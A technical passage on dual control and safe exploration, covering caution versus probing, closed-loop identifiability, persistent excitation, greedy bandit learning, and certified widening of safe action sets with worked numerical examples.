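The Bellman equation defines the controller's best input, but Tse gives three reasons why that input is hard to compute. Summarizing what the controller knows may take infinitely many numbers, or a list that grows at every step. The future cost J generally has no explicit formula. Storing the best input for every possible state of knowledge also takes an impractical amount of memory.

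The best inputs are hard to compute even in the smallest cases. Klenske and Hennig consider a system with one unknown gain and only two inputs to choose. The second input depends on the first reading through a ratio of polynomials, and the average cost over all possible readings has no closed form, so they estimate it by random sampling. The estimated cost is lowest at points on either side of zero, so the best first input is a deliberate push in either direction.

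More unknowns make the computation much harder. In *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control*, dynamic programming matched the alternative method on problems with one or two dimensions. With three dimensions, it had to use such a coarse grid that its policies scored 43.0, compared with 35.3 for the alternative (lower is better).

There has been theoretical progress on restricted versions of the problem. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, replace the normally distributed noise with a simpler kind that has the same mean and variance. They prove that an optimal policy then exists and that standard algorithms approach the optimal cost. Rantzer's minimax paper, which considers the worst case instead of the average one, gives an explicit solution for a single input when only the input's effect is unknown. The optimal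 policy adds a random component to the input while data are scarce and becomes certainty-equivalent once there are enough.

### A comparison of controllers

In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) measured how much probing is worth in a small example. Their approximation to the Bellman equation divides the expected cost into three parts: a deterministic part, a caution part that rises with the size of the input, and a probing part that falls as the input grows. In one case, the deterministic part alone was lowest at an input of 2.53. With all three parts included, the total was lowest at 1.33, because the steep rise in the caution part outweighed the gain from better estimates.

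The system has a state x that starts at zero and should stay there, a steady push away from zero, and an input whose effect b is unknown. The controller acts twice. The cost is half the weighted sum of the squared states and inputs. Bar-Shalom and Tse ran seven cases, with 10,000 simulated runs for each first input they compared, and found the best first input by search. Three of the cases are:

| Case | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious | Approximate dual | Optimum |
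|---|---|---|---|---|
| II: estimate of b is −0.5 | input 5.30, cost 17.18 | input 2.69, cost 12.53 | input 2.00, cost 12.65 | input 2.46, cost 12.50 |
| IV: estimate of b is 0 | input 0, cost 24.10 | input 0, cost 24.10 | input 2.40, cost 18.70 | input 1.67, cost 17.60 |
| VII: estimate of b is −0.5, and the first error is free | input 0.34, cost 0.656 | input 0.49, cost 0.633 | input 0.08, cost 0.681 | input 0.85, cost 0.605 |

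In Case IV, inputs carry a small penalty, so even the certainty-equivalent controller leaves the input at zero when it estimates that the input has no effect, which keeps it from learning b. Two other learning algorithms in the comparison also chose zero. With no input, the push moves x to about 6 by the end. A first input of 1.67 reveals the sign and rough size of b in time for the second input to counter much of that movement. The optimal policy incurs a total penalty 27% lower than doing nothing does, and the approximate dual controller achieves most of that reduction.

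In Case II, the cautious controller's loss is within 0.3% of the optimum, even though it gives no weight to gaining information. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute such results to the short horizon and to accidental learning, since any input large enough to be useful also reveals something about b. The loss under certainty equivalence is 37% above the optimum, so nearly all of the possible improvement comes from caution rather than probing.

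Case VII shows that an approximate controller designed to value information can still perform badly. The first error carries no penalty, so the first step is the ideal time to probe, and the optimal controller does use a larger input than the cautious one. But the controller designed to value information chose an input of 0.08 and performed worst of the four. Bar-Shalom and Tse conclude that none of the algorithms is superior overall and call for tests over longer horizons. Because they involve only two decisions, these cases provide little evidence about the kind of slow, repeated turn-off shown in the earlier table.

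In *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, Bar-Shalom (1985) later classified control problems by whether uncertainty should make the controller more or less aggressive. This helps engineers judge where a sophisticated algorithm is likely to be worth the effort.

### Substitutes for the optimum

Engineers can't find the optimum for most systems, so they modify simpler rules. *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) explains that many of these methods start from the cautious controller and add active probing. Ritschel's lecture lists the standard methods, and the dial shows what they do.

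The simplest remedy is a minimum input size. If the cautious law gives an input smaller than 0.5 in magnitude, the controller uses 0.5 with the same sign. In the drifting example, the variance then settles at about 0.68 instead of rising forever. The first such input raises the expected squared error by only about 0.1. Ritschel remarks that a minimum doesn't prevent turn-off, but adds movement when turn-off happens.

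An engineer can instead cap the uncertainty and have the controller calculate the input needed to stay under the cap. To reduce the variance from 1 to 0.5 with one reading, the dial controller needs an input of at least 1. The controller then probes less as its estimate improves, whereas a fixed minimum input keeps disturbing the system even when the estimate is already good.

Another approach adds an information term to the one-step objective. If the controller minimizes the squared error plus 4 times the next variance, then at b̂ = 0 and p = 1 it chooses an input of 1 or −1, so it escapes the trap. If the estimate stayed at zero, the controller would stop probing once the variance fell to 0.25.

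The form and weight of this term matter, however. Another version in Ritschel's lecture leads to the law u = b̂w/(b̂² − ρp), where ρ is the weight on information. Setting ρ to −1 gives the cautious law, and setting it to 0 gives certainty equivalence. For the dial with b̂ = 0.2 and p = 1, the cautious input is 0.19 and the certainty-equivalence input is 5. The input rises to 10 at ρ = 0.02 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 0.04. When b̂ is zero, any negative ρ still gives an input of zero.

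In some problems, the objective already includes an information term. In *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026), the controller steers a system toward an operating point that it has to discover. The expected squared distance from that point is the sum of the squared distance from the current best guess and the uncertainty of that guess. Minimizing the sum therefore rewards both tracking and learning, and the engineer doesn't have to choose a weight to balance them.

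Finally, the controller can add a test signal to the cautious input, such as a sequence that switches between +0.5 and −0.5 in an apparently random order. If there are several unknowns, the signal must keep varying enough in every relevant direction for the controller to determine them all, a property called persistent excitation.

### From controllers to overseers

Turn-off and lock-in both leave a system ignorant, but for different reasons. The cautious law forbids no input. It minimizes expected error, so at b̂ = 0.2 the controller chooses an input of 0.19 even though it could choose 5. An engineer can fix turn-off by changing the controller's objective, but that would not help the locked-in learner in the earlier pump example, however highly it valued information.

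The engineering substitutes also work only if the probing input is allowed. An agent whose overseer has verified only u = 0 cannot use a minimum input of 0.5. Dual control with hard safety limits, as in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025), must choose its probes from actions that pass the safety check. Lucky noise sometimes gets a cautious controller unstuck, but it cannot help a locked-in agent because the agent's remaining models all predict the same readings.

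An overseer with no absolute ban still makes the cautious controller's one-step error if it approves each action only when the action's own expected benefit exceeds its own expected harm. It gives no value to what a trial would teach, so it rejects trials whose information would make up for their expected harm within a few decisions. The Bellman equation corrects this error when later gains can make up for the harm. In the worked example, the trial at u = 1 was worthwhile because at least three steps followed it. After an irreversible error, there may be no later steps in which to make up the loss.

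Drift also matters to a strict overseer. The proofs about verified safe sets relied on the truth staying fixed, in which case the permitted set never has to shrink. In the earlier dose example, the overseer could verify doses up to 4 from a bound of 0.25 on θ. If θ can rise by 0.01 a month, then after ten months without new readings the bound is 0.35, and the overseer can verify only doses up to about 2.9. An agent that uses very small doses during those months gets readings too weak to tighten the bound, so it loses permission for some of the larger doses it was once allowed.

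## Why data from an unvaried policy may not tell models apart

A controller that has turned off learns little because its inputs are tiny, but one with large inputs can learn just as little if it always chooses them by the same rule. For example, if a ship's autopilot always sets the rudder angle in fixed proportion to the ship's deviation from course, its log will contain many deviations and corrections but no record of how the ship responds to a different correction for the same deviation.

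A system is closed-loop identifiable if an engineer can recover its parameters from data gathered while a feedback rule chooses the inputs. Engineers often have no other data. Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* that an unstable system cannot run without feedback, and that drones and robot arms operate under feedback for safety.

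### Two models that fit the same data

Let x be a deviation, u the correction and x′ the next deviation:

x′ = ax + bu + random disturbance

The controller applies u = −kx with a fixed k. Substituting this gives

x′ = (a − bk)x + random disturbance

The data can therefore reveal the single number a − bk, but not a and b separately. Leaving out the disturbance, two models compare as follows:

| Model (a, b) | Next deviation at k = 0.5 | Next deviation at k = 0.25 |
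|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5x | 0.75x |
| (1.5, 2) | 0.5x | x |

The models make identical predictions at k = 0.5, but at k = 0.25 deviations die out under one model and persist under the other.

More data at k = 0.5 do not help. If the disturbances have variance 1, a million steps determine a − 0.5b with a standard error of about 0.001, yet every pair with a = 0.5 + 0.5b still fits equally well. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give a similar example and note that knowing k does not help. Knowing a would help, because if a is 1, only b = 1 fits.

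### Persistent excitation

The two models differ by 0.5 in a and by 1 in b, so their predictions differ by 0.5x + u. Under the rule u = −0.5x, this difference is zero at every step, however much x varies. To separate the models, the data must keep including steps where 0.5x + u is not zero.

Persistent excitation is the same requirement for every combination at once. Collect the signals that multiply the unknown parameters into a vector φ_t, which here is (x_t, u_t). The signals are persistently exciting if there is some δ > 0 such that, for all large enough N,

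(1/N) Σ φ_t φ_tᵀ ≥ δI

where the sum runs over N steps and I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that for every direction z of length 1, the average of (zᵀφ_t)² is at least δ, so no combination of the parameters goes untested.

The fixed rule fails this condition because the matrix on the left has a determinant of zero. Its rows are (X, −0.5X) and (−0.5X, 0.25X), where X is the average of x².

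When a system responds to several past inputs, engineers put the input's last m values into φ_t and call the input persistently exciting of order m. A constant input reaches only order 1, because its last two values are always equal. A stream of independent random values reaches every order.

### An outside signal or a change of rule

Gustavsson and colleagues give two ways to make closed-loop data informative. In one, the engineer adds an outside signal r, so that u = −kx + r. If r varies independently of x, the determinant becomes X times the variance of r, which is above zero. They prove that this works for any feedback rule, as long as the loop contains a delay and there are as many independent, persistently exciting outside signals as inputs.

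The engineer can instead switch between feedback rules. In the example, data at k = 0.5 give a − 0.5b = 0.5, and data at k = 0.25 give a − 0.25b = 0.75. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = 1, and then a = 1. If a system has as many inputs as outputs, two sufficiently different rules are enough. If it has more inputs than outputs, the number of rules must be at least 1 + (inputs/outputs).

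A single fixed rule can also suffice if it is complicated enough, for example because it reacts to many past values. But the engineer then has to know in advance how many past values the system itself depends on. Gustavsson and colleagues show that nobody can check this afterwards from the data, because a more complicated system could have produced the same data.

Feedback does not have to make the estimates worse. Suppose the disturbances have variance 1 and safety limits the variance of x to 1.5. At k = 0.5, the disturbances alone bring the variance of x to 1.33, so an outside signal can have a variance of only 0.125. The determinant is 1.5 × 0.125, or about 0.19. At k = 1, the controller cancels each deviation completely, so the outside signal can have a variance of 0.5, and the determinant rises to 0.75. Without any outside signal, switching between k = 0.42 and k = 1.58, with half the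 time on each, also gives 0.75.

Gustavsson and colleagues' rule of thumb from such cases is to hold the output as steady as possible and use the rest of the allowance for an outside signal. They acknowledge that finding the rule that keeps the output steadiest is nearly the same as already knowing the system.

### When the controller chooses its own rule

A certainty-equivalent controller supplies some of the missing variation by changing k as its estimates change, but these changes fade as the estimates settle. *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) describes how exploration then ceases and the controller learns only how the system behaves under its final rule.

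The Dutch mathematician Jan Willem Polderman worked out which final rules are possible. In Polderman (1986), in *A note on the structure of two subsets of the parameter space*, two sets of models describe the outcome:

- G contains the models that the loop cannot contradict. If the controller believes such a model and applies the rule that is best for it, the real system behaves exactly as the model predicts, so the controller never changes its mind.
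- H contains the models whose best rule is also the best rule for the real system.

A controller that settles in G but outside H is permanently wrong in a way that costs something. One of Polderman's own examples uses a = 1 and b = 1 as the truth. The cost in each step is ½x² + u², and the best k is 0.5. Three models show the possibilities:

| Model (a, b) | Best k for this model | Predicted next deviation at that k | Actual next deviation at that k | Member of |
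|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the truth | 0.5 | 0.5x | 0.5x | G and H |
| (0.815, 0.259) | 0.25 | 0.75x | 0.75x | G only |
| (1.1, 1.4) | 0.5 | 0.4x | 0.5x | H only |

A controller with the estimates (0.815, 0.259) underestimates the effect of its input, so it corrects too weakly, and all the data it then collects fit those estimates. With disturbances of variance 1, its loss is about 1.29 per step, compared with 1 under the best rule. If the estimates are instead (1.1, 1.4), the controller already applies the best rule, but its predictions are wrong, so it revises its estimates and may abandon the rule.

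In this example, G and H have only the true model in common. A model in both sets has a best k of 0.5 and predicts 0.5x, so 2a − b = 1. Polderman's equation for H can be written as (a + b)(2a − b) = 2, so a + b = 2, and therefore a = b = 1.

Polderman, in *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control*, proves the general version for linear systems with quadratic costs. In discrete time, G and H have only the true system in common whenever the true state matrix A is invertible, as almost all matrices are. In continuous time, this always holds. So if a controller of this kind has settled on the best rule, it has also identified the system, even though many models share that rule.

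The result depends on there being a penalty on inputs. Without one, the best rule in the example cancels the deviation completely, so k = a/b = 1. Data at k = 1 then show only that a equals b, but k = 1 is best for every such model, so not knowing their shared value does no harm. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) generalize this in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*. They call a change in the parameters "invisible" if data under the best rule cannot reveal it, and "harmless" if it leaves the resulting controller's performance unchanged to second order. If every invisible change is harmless, a certainty-equivalent controller that explores briefly at the start has expected regret over T steps that grows no faster than the square of log T. They also prove that in a family of systems around one where the condition fails, no method can guarantee regret that grows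 more slowly than √T. Ignoring constants, these bounds are about 190 and 1,000 after a million steps.

### A counterexample and an optimistic remedy

The problem also arises outside linear control. In *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set* (1979), Borkar and Varaiya studied systems that move between states with probabilities that depend on the action and on an unknown parameter. Their controller takes the parameter value that best fits the data and applies the rule assigned to that value. The estimate converges to a value that predicts the system correctly under the controller's final rule but can be wrong about every other action. Their counterexample shows that the controller can settle on a false value and perform worse than necessary forever.

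In a simplified example, a workshop can repair engines by method A or method B, and the operator considers two models of how often each method succeeds. Under both models, A succeeds 50% of the time. B succeeds 80% of the time under the true model but only 30% under the false one. The operator always uses the method with the higher success rate under whichever model has fit the data better so far.

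Suppose the first repair uses B and fails, which happens 20% of the time. A failure of B is 3.5 times as likely under the false model, so the operator switches to A. Both models give A the same chance of success, so repairs with A never change that ratio, and the operator never tries B again.

A 1974 theorem by Petr Mandl rules out such traps if any two models make different predictions for every action in every state. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition highly restrictive. The workshop doesn't meet it because the two models make the same predictions about A.

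One remedy is to tilt the estimate toward models that promise better results. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces it to a 1982 paper by Kumar and Becker. In Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, the controller picks the model that minimizes

(sum of squared prediction errors) + μ_t × (lowest cost achievable under the model)

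The weight μ_t must grow without limit, because otherwise it might never overcome an early run of bad luck. But it must grow more slowly than log t, or it would override the evidence.

The added term works because no false model in G predicts a lower cost than the true model does. A false model in G correctly predicts the cost of the rule the controller is using, and that rule cannot cost less than the best rule, whose cost the true model predicts. In Polderman's example, the false model predicts a cost of 1.29 per step and the true model predicts 1, so the added term favors the true model.

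In the workshop, the equivalent is to add μ_t times the best available success rate to each model's log-likelihood. After the failed repair, the false model leads by log 3.5, or about 1.25. The true model's bonus is larger by 0.3μ_t, so the operator returns to B once μ_t exceeds about 4.2. With μ_t = 2√(log t), that happens around the 80th repair. If B were the poor method, further failures would increase the false model's lead, and the operator would go back to A for longer and longer periods.

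Campi and Kumar prove that their controller reaches the lowest possible long-run average cost for almost every linear system in a known bounded set. Mete and colleagues applied the idea to a much larger learner, DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model. Adding an optimistic term raised its average score from 97% to 153% of a human reference score on a benchmark of Atari games with limited play.

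But this remedy is the opposite of the rule for a verified safe set. An optimistic learner acts on the most favorable model the evidence allows, while a strict overseer acts on the least favorable. Returning to B is sensible if a failed repair wastes an hour, but not if it might destroy the workshop.

### The case that ordinary operation teaches enough

A doctor who probes deliberately, giving a patient the treatment that looks worse in order to learn about it, sacrifices that patient's interests for those of later patients. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) argue in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that this is often unnecessary, because differences among patients already provide the variation needed to learn.

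In their setting, each patient has a vector of features X, such as age and blood pressure, and a treatment's average benefit is a linear function of those features. A greedy learner always picks the treatment with the highest estimated benefit and sees only that treatment's result. The treatment that looks best varies from patient to patient because their features differ.

Bastani and colleagues rely on a condition called covariate diversity, which resembles persistent excitation. It requires a fixed λ > 0 such that, for every vector u, the average of XXᵀ is at least λI when patients with Xᵀu < 0 are counted as zero. With two treatments, u stands for the estimated difference between them, so the patients with Xᵀu ≥ 0 are those who will receive a given treatment. Each treatment therefore goes to a varied group of patients, whatever the learner's current estimates are. They prove that with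 two treatments, greedy learning under this condition achieves the best possible rate of regret.

They also cite a comparison on 524 public datasets, in which a greedy learner had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. This is good evidence that deliberate exploration often loses more reward than it gains. But the greedy learner did not clearly win on the remaining datasets, and a learner has no advance information about which kind of problem it faces.

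Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, show that a little natural variation can be enough for greedy learning to work. In their model, an opponent chooses the features of every option to make learning as hard as possible, and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is then added to those features. If the same unknown coefficients apply to all the options, greedy learning needs no initial data, and its regret over T rounds is bounded by roughly √T/σ², so halving σ quadruples the bound. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) later improved this bound substantially.

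If each option has its own coefficients, however, the learner needs some initial results for every option. The number required does not depend on T. Without these results, greedy learning has, in some simple cases, a constant probability of regret proportional to T. An option that starts with a very poor estimate may never look best, even with the noise.

With two treatments, covariate diversity rules this out, but the condition does not always hold. It fails, for example, if a treatment can have a baseline effect that is the same for all patients. One treatment may then seem worse for every patient, so nobody receives it.

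Natural disturbances can give a regulator the variation it needs to learn, as varied patients do for a greedy doctor. If an engineer knows b and only a is uncertain, the disturbances keep x moving, so the engineer can work out a from a − bk without adding a signal. Vignola and colleagues cite results showing that certainty-equivalent controllers learn quickly when the engineer knows the effects of the inputs. They also show that if inputs are not penalized, the engineer needs to know only the directions in which inputs can push the state, not how strongly.

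A controller can even find the right input without ever learning the parameters. *Certainty Equivalence and An Identification Problem from Econometry* (Sternby, 1978) analyzes a model in which the output is b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ plus noise. The controller sets u₁ to reach a target while u₂ stays constant. In the long run, a line of estimates for b₁ and b₂ fits the data, and every point on it leads to the correct u₁. The controller would need the separate values of b₁ and b₂ if u₂ or the target changed, but frequent irregular changes in either would also provide the variation needed to learn them.

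### Runs that settle on a false value

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, show how ordinary operation can fail even with a single unknown. Their basic model is

y = θx + noise

After each reading, a certainty-equivalent controller estimates θ by least squares and sets its next input, x. In the simulation, the true θ is 2.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the best input is θ − 1. If the controller estimates θ to be 1, it sets x = 0. At x = 0 the output is pure noise, so the estimate stays at 1.

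Keskin and Zeevi ran the simulation 2,000 times, and in 20% of the runs the estimate settled on 1. The split was stable after 10,000 rounds, and the estimates in those runs were still close to 1 after 30,000. Keskin and Zeevi prove that such failures always have a probability above zero in this kind of model. They call this incomplete learning, a term from the economist Michael Rothschild, who had shown that even an optimal learner may have reason to stop early.

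The controller can get stuck even when its estimate is only close to 1. When the estimate is 1.1, the input is 0.1, and the controller would need 3,600 readings at that input to bring the standard error of the estimate down to 0.5. At an input of 1.5, the correct value, it would need 16. As in turn-off, weak inputs slow learning, which keeps the inputs weak.

Learning without deliberate probing does succeed under some conditions that Keskin and Zeevi identify:

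- **The controller can rule out the uninformative estimate.** Suppose it knows that θ is at least 1.5. Its input is then always at least 0.5, every reading is informative, and the estimate converges to the truth with probability 1.
- **The truth drifts away from the uninformative value fast enough.** Movement alone is not sufficient. When θ cycled between 2.5 and 4.5, the estimate still settled on 1 in 20% of the runs.
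- **The controller limits its memory.** Keskin and Zeevi choose the estimation window adaptively and prove that this avoids incomplete learning in a broad class of stable and slowly changing environments. An estimate based on fewer readings moves more with the noise, and the inputs move with it.

When a controller has limited memory, ordinary operation can be hard to distinguish from probing. The controller always chooses the input that looks best, but its designer has deliberately made its estimates fluctuate more than the full data would justify.

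Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, show that with finite lists of options and models, greedy learning fails exactly when one of the models is a decoy. A decoy is a model whose best option is actually inferior, but which correctly predicts how well that option performs. The false model in the workshop is a decoy because it recommends A and correctly gives A a success rate of 50%. If the operator knew that the two success rates add up to 130%, a rate of 50% for A would imply 80% for B, which would rule out the decoy.

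Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning fails in almost all linear problems with a fixed set of options, and in almost all problems where the learner knows only that similar options have similar results. Failure here means that the learner has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck forever. They also find that when circumstances vary from round to round, greedy learning succeeds if rewards are linear and the circumstances are diverse enough. If the learner knows only that similar options have similar results, greedy learning still fails in almost all cases.

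### Whether information keeps accumulating

Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate in their model always converges to one of two values. Which one depends on J_t, the sum of the squared inputs up to round t, which measures the accumulated information about θ. The estimate converges to the truth if J_t grows without limit, and to the uninformative value if J_t levels off at a finite value.

With several unknowns, the test applies separately to each direction z, where the accumulated information is the sum of (zᵀφ_t)². Campi and Kumar call a direction unexcited if this sum stays finite, and the long-run error of least squares lies entirely within the unexcited directions. In the example with k fixed at 0.5, the sum for the combination 0.5x + u stays zero at every step. Vignola and colleagues' distinction still applies, so a finite sum matters only if the unresolved difference would change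 what the controller should do.

This test is weaker than persistent excitation, which requires information to grow in proportion to time. Suppose an engineer adds a test signal whose size shrinks over the rounds:

| Size of the signal in round t | Sum of squares after a million rounds | Grows without limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | yes |
| 1/t^(1/4) | about 2,000 | yes |
| 1/√t | about 14 | yes |
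| 1/t | about 1.6 | no |

Only the constant signal is persistently exciting. With a quadratic cost, the sum of squares also roughly measures how much the signal adds to the cost. Engineers can therefore let a test signal fade and still learn. A signal that shrinks as 1/t^(1/4) has a total cost that grows as √T, and Vignola and colleagues note that no method can guarantee a better rate of regret for entirely unknown linear systems.

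Information that grows without limit may still accumulate too slowly to be useful. The signal that shrinks as 1/√t passes the test of unlimited growth, but a million rounds of it provide no more information than 14 rounds of the constant signal. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, Greedy-First, therefore checks the rate as well. It begins without exploring, repeatedly tests whether its data are varied enough for its estimates to improve at the best possible rate, and starts to explore only when the test fails.

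### How a safety rule narrows the data further

All these learners can take any action that looks good enough, but an overseer who permits only verified actions removes some of the variation that makes ordinary operation informative. A greedy doctor learns about every treatment from varied patients because each treatment looks best for some of them. Under this overseer, no patient receives an unverified treatment, however promising it looks for them, so the doctor learns nothing more about it from the variety of patients.

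The two remedies of Gustavsson and colleagues also need the overseer's permission. Suppose the overseer requires that deviations die out, so a − bk must lie between −1 and 1. The loop has run at k = 0.5 for a long time, so the overseer knows that a − 0.5b = 0.5, but doesn't know b. If (1.5, 2) is still a possible model, the overseer must forbid k = 0.25, because deviations would persist under that model. But it can safely permit a switch to k = 0.6 and learn from the result, because the next deviation would be 0.4x under (1, 1) and 0.3x under (1.5, 2).

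How far k may move depends on the largest b that the overseer considers possible. If b lies between 0 and 10, every k between 0.45 and 0.65 passes the check. Switching k within that range will eventually reveal b, and the permitted range can then widen toward the true safe range of 0 to 2. If b could be arbitrarily large, even the smallest change in k would be unsafe under some model that fits all the data. Only k = 0.5 then passes, and data at k = 0.5 can never narrow the range of b. Adding an outside signal would not help, because its effect is also multiplied by b, so a signal of any size would cause unacceptable harm under some remaining model. The overseer is therefore stuck at k = 0.5, even though the controller works well, the daily data are varied and the estimate of a − 0.5b is nearly perfect.

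## The view that the safe set can be widened in certified steps

If the overseer in the last example knows that b lies between 0 and 10, the controller can move k a little, learn from the result and then be allowed a wider range. Supporters of certified widening want agents to do this deliberately. The agent tries only actions that have already passed the safety check, and it prefers those whose results could help verify that more actions are safe.

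### How SafeOpt chooses its trials

Much of this work builds on SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced for problems such as spinal stimulation. Each action x has an unknown score f(x), and x is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h.

SafeOpt models the scores as a Gaussian process, so the scores of any group of actions follow a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between the scores of any two actions. Suppose every score has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an exact measurement gives one action a score of 1.5. If another action's score has correlation k with it, its predicted score is now 1.5k, with a standard deviation of √(1 − k²). At k = 0.95 the prediction is 1.43 ± 0.31, and at k = 0.5 it is 0.75 ± 0.87.

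From the predicted mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), SafeOpt computes a lower and an upper bound:

l(x) = μ(x) − √β σ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + √β σ(x)

The factor √β must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds hold for all actions in all rounds. In Prajapat and colleagues' version, √β includes B, a limit on how large and irregular the unknown function can be. The overseer has to know B in advance.

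SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast scores change with distance. An action at distance d from x scores at least l(x) − Ld, so it passes the check if that number is at least h.

Each round then has four steps:

1. Update the bounds and add every action that now passes the check.
2. Find the maximizers, the verified actions that could still be the best one. Their upper bound is at least as high as every verified action's lower bound.
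3. Find the expanders, the verified actions that would verify something new if their score turned out to equal their upper bound.
4. Try the maximizer or expander with the widest bounds.

For example, suppose a device has settings spaced one unit apart, h is 1 and L is 2. Settings 1 to 3 are verified:

| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Maximizer? | Expander? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
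| 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 | no | no |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 1.4 | yes | no |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 | no | yes |

SafeOpt tries setting 3, although setting 2 scores higher if the bounds are right, because a score of 3.1 at setting 3 would guarantee at least 1.1 at setting 4. If repeated readings raise setting 3's lower bound to 3.0, setting 4 passes.

### What the guarantee covers

Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt converges to the best action reachable under the safety constraint. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains their definition of reachable. The reachable set is built from the starting set by repeatedly adding every action that must be safe given the Lipschitz condition, until nothing more can be added. The definition also allows for a small error ε in the scores, because noisy readings can't determine them exactly. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*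 (2016), which extends SafeOpt to several constraints at once, presents the best score in this set as the highest that any safe algorithm could achieve from the same start.

SafeOpt can waste trials. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that it expands the safe set in all directions, including those already known to be inferior, and proposes a method that expands the set only where the best action might lie. That suits an agent with one fixed task, but an overseer who expects new tasks later may still want the wider set.

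### From single trials to moving machines

SafeOpt assumes that the agent can try any verified action at any time, but a robot has to travel to the state it will test and must not get stuck there. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reviews early work on this problem. Turchetta and colleagues' SafeMDP restricted the agent to testing states it could physically reach, and a later algorithm, GoOSE, directed the exploration toward a goal. Berkenkamp and colleagues used learned models to find regions from which a controller can always bring a machine back to rest. Shinde and colleagues also account for random movement, such as a rover skidding on sand. A state passes their check only if it is safe, the robot can reach it without leaving the safe states, and the robot has a guaranteed way back.

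When the engineer knows how the robot moves and only the safety constraint is unknown, the robot can focus its sampling on the edge of the region verified as safe. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) proves that this is enough to learn the whole reachable region, up to a tolerance, in finite time.

Prajapat and colleagues address the harder case, in which the machine's movement is uncertain and it cannot steer exactly to the state it is meant to test. Their planner looks for a policy that is safe under every remaining model and that, under at least one of them, passes through a poorly understood state. If the machine reaches that state, it gets the intended reading. If it ends up somewhere else, it still learns from the deviation that the model was inaccurate along the way.

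Small errors can build up over a long plan, however. If each one-step prediction is accurate to within e, the planned and actual paths differ after h steps by at most

e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

Over 20 steps, this limit is about 9e if L is 0.9 and about 187e if L is 1.2. The planner may learn nothing new from a deviation smaller than the limit, so it has to look for states with much greater uncertainty. When L is above 1, Prajapat and colleagues' limit on learning time grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

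The SageDynX algorithm learns only as much as its task requires. It compares the highest reward under the most favorable model not yet ruled out with a reward it can guarantee, and stops exploring when the two are close. With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine stays safe throughout and its final policy is close to the best safe policy connected to the starting policies. The machine never has to be reset between trials.

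Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone tracing a heart-shaped path and a simulated racing car. They compared it with a controller that never learned and with one that explored for a fixed period (500 steps for the drone, 1,000 for the car) before turning to the task. Averaged over ten runs, SageDynX's accumulated shortfall was about a tenth of the others'. Its guarantee holds only if the machine starts in a region where it can safely get from any point to any other under every model not yet ruled out, and already knows its dynamics there to within a tolerance.

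### Probing with a backup plan

In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, the unknowns are a few physical constants, such as a drone's drag coefficient, each within a known range. The planner computes a backup route and a tube around it that contains the drone's position for every remaining value of the constants and every allowed disturbance. It also generates informative detours that rejoin the backup route. It rejects a detour if its tube breaks a safety limit or if the mission's predicted cost would exceed a budget. It scores the rest by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty, with a penalty for length, and the drone flies the best one. If none passes, the drone stays on the backup route. The readings narrow the ranges, so later routes can be less cautious.

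The paper proves that the drone stays safe and the planned mission stays within budget if the drone stays inside its tubes and narrower ranges never increase the cost of the backup route. In a simulation with one unknown drag coefficient, a six-second detour helped cut the uncertainty by 88%, and the mission's cost was 82.5% of what it was without learning.

With two unknown coefficients and a narrow corridor, the cost fell to 81.3%. The range for one coefficient shrank by 88.8%, but the range for the other shrank by only 34%. The corridor ruled out many detours, partly because the planner checked their safety only after designing them. A planner that took the walls into account from the start might have found more usable probes.

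Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, developed the method further and compared it with two alternatives. Passive learning uses whatever data the normal mission produces, and weighted learning adds a fixed reward for information to the controller's objective. Mission costs, as percentages of the cost without learning, were:

| Simulated task | Passive learning | Weighted learning | Certified detours |
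|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, layout 1 | 70.9 | 91.3 | 64.1 |
| Drone, layout 2 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 77.7 |
| Drone, layout 3 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| Racing car | 14.9 | 15.3 | 14.5 |

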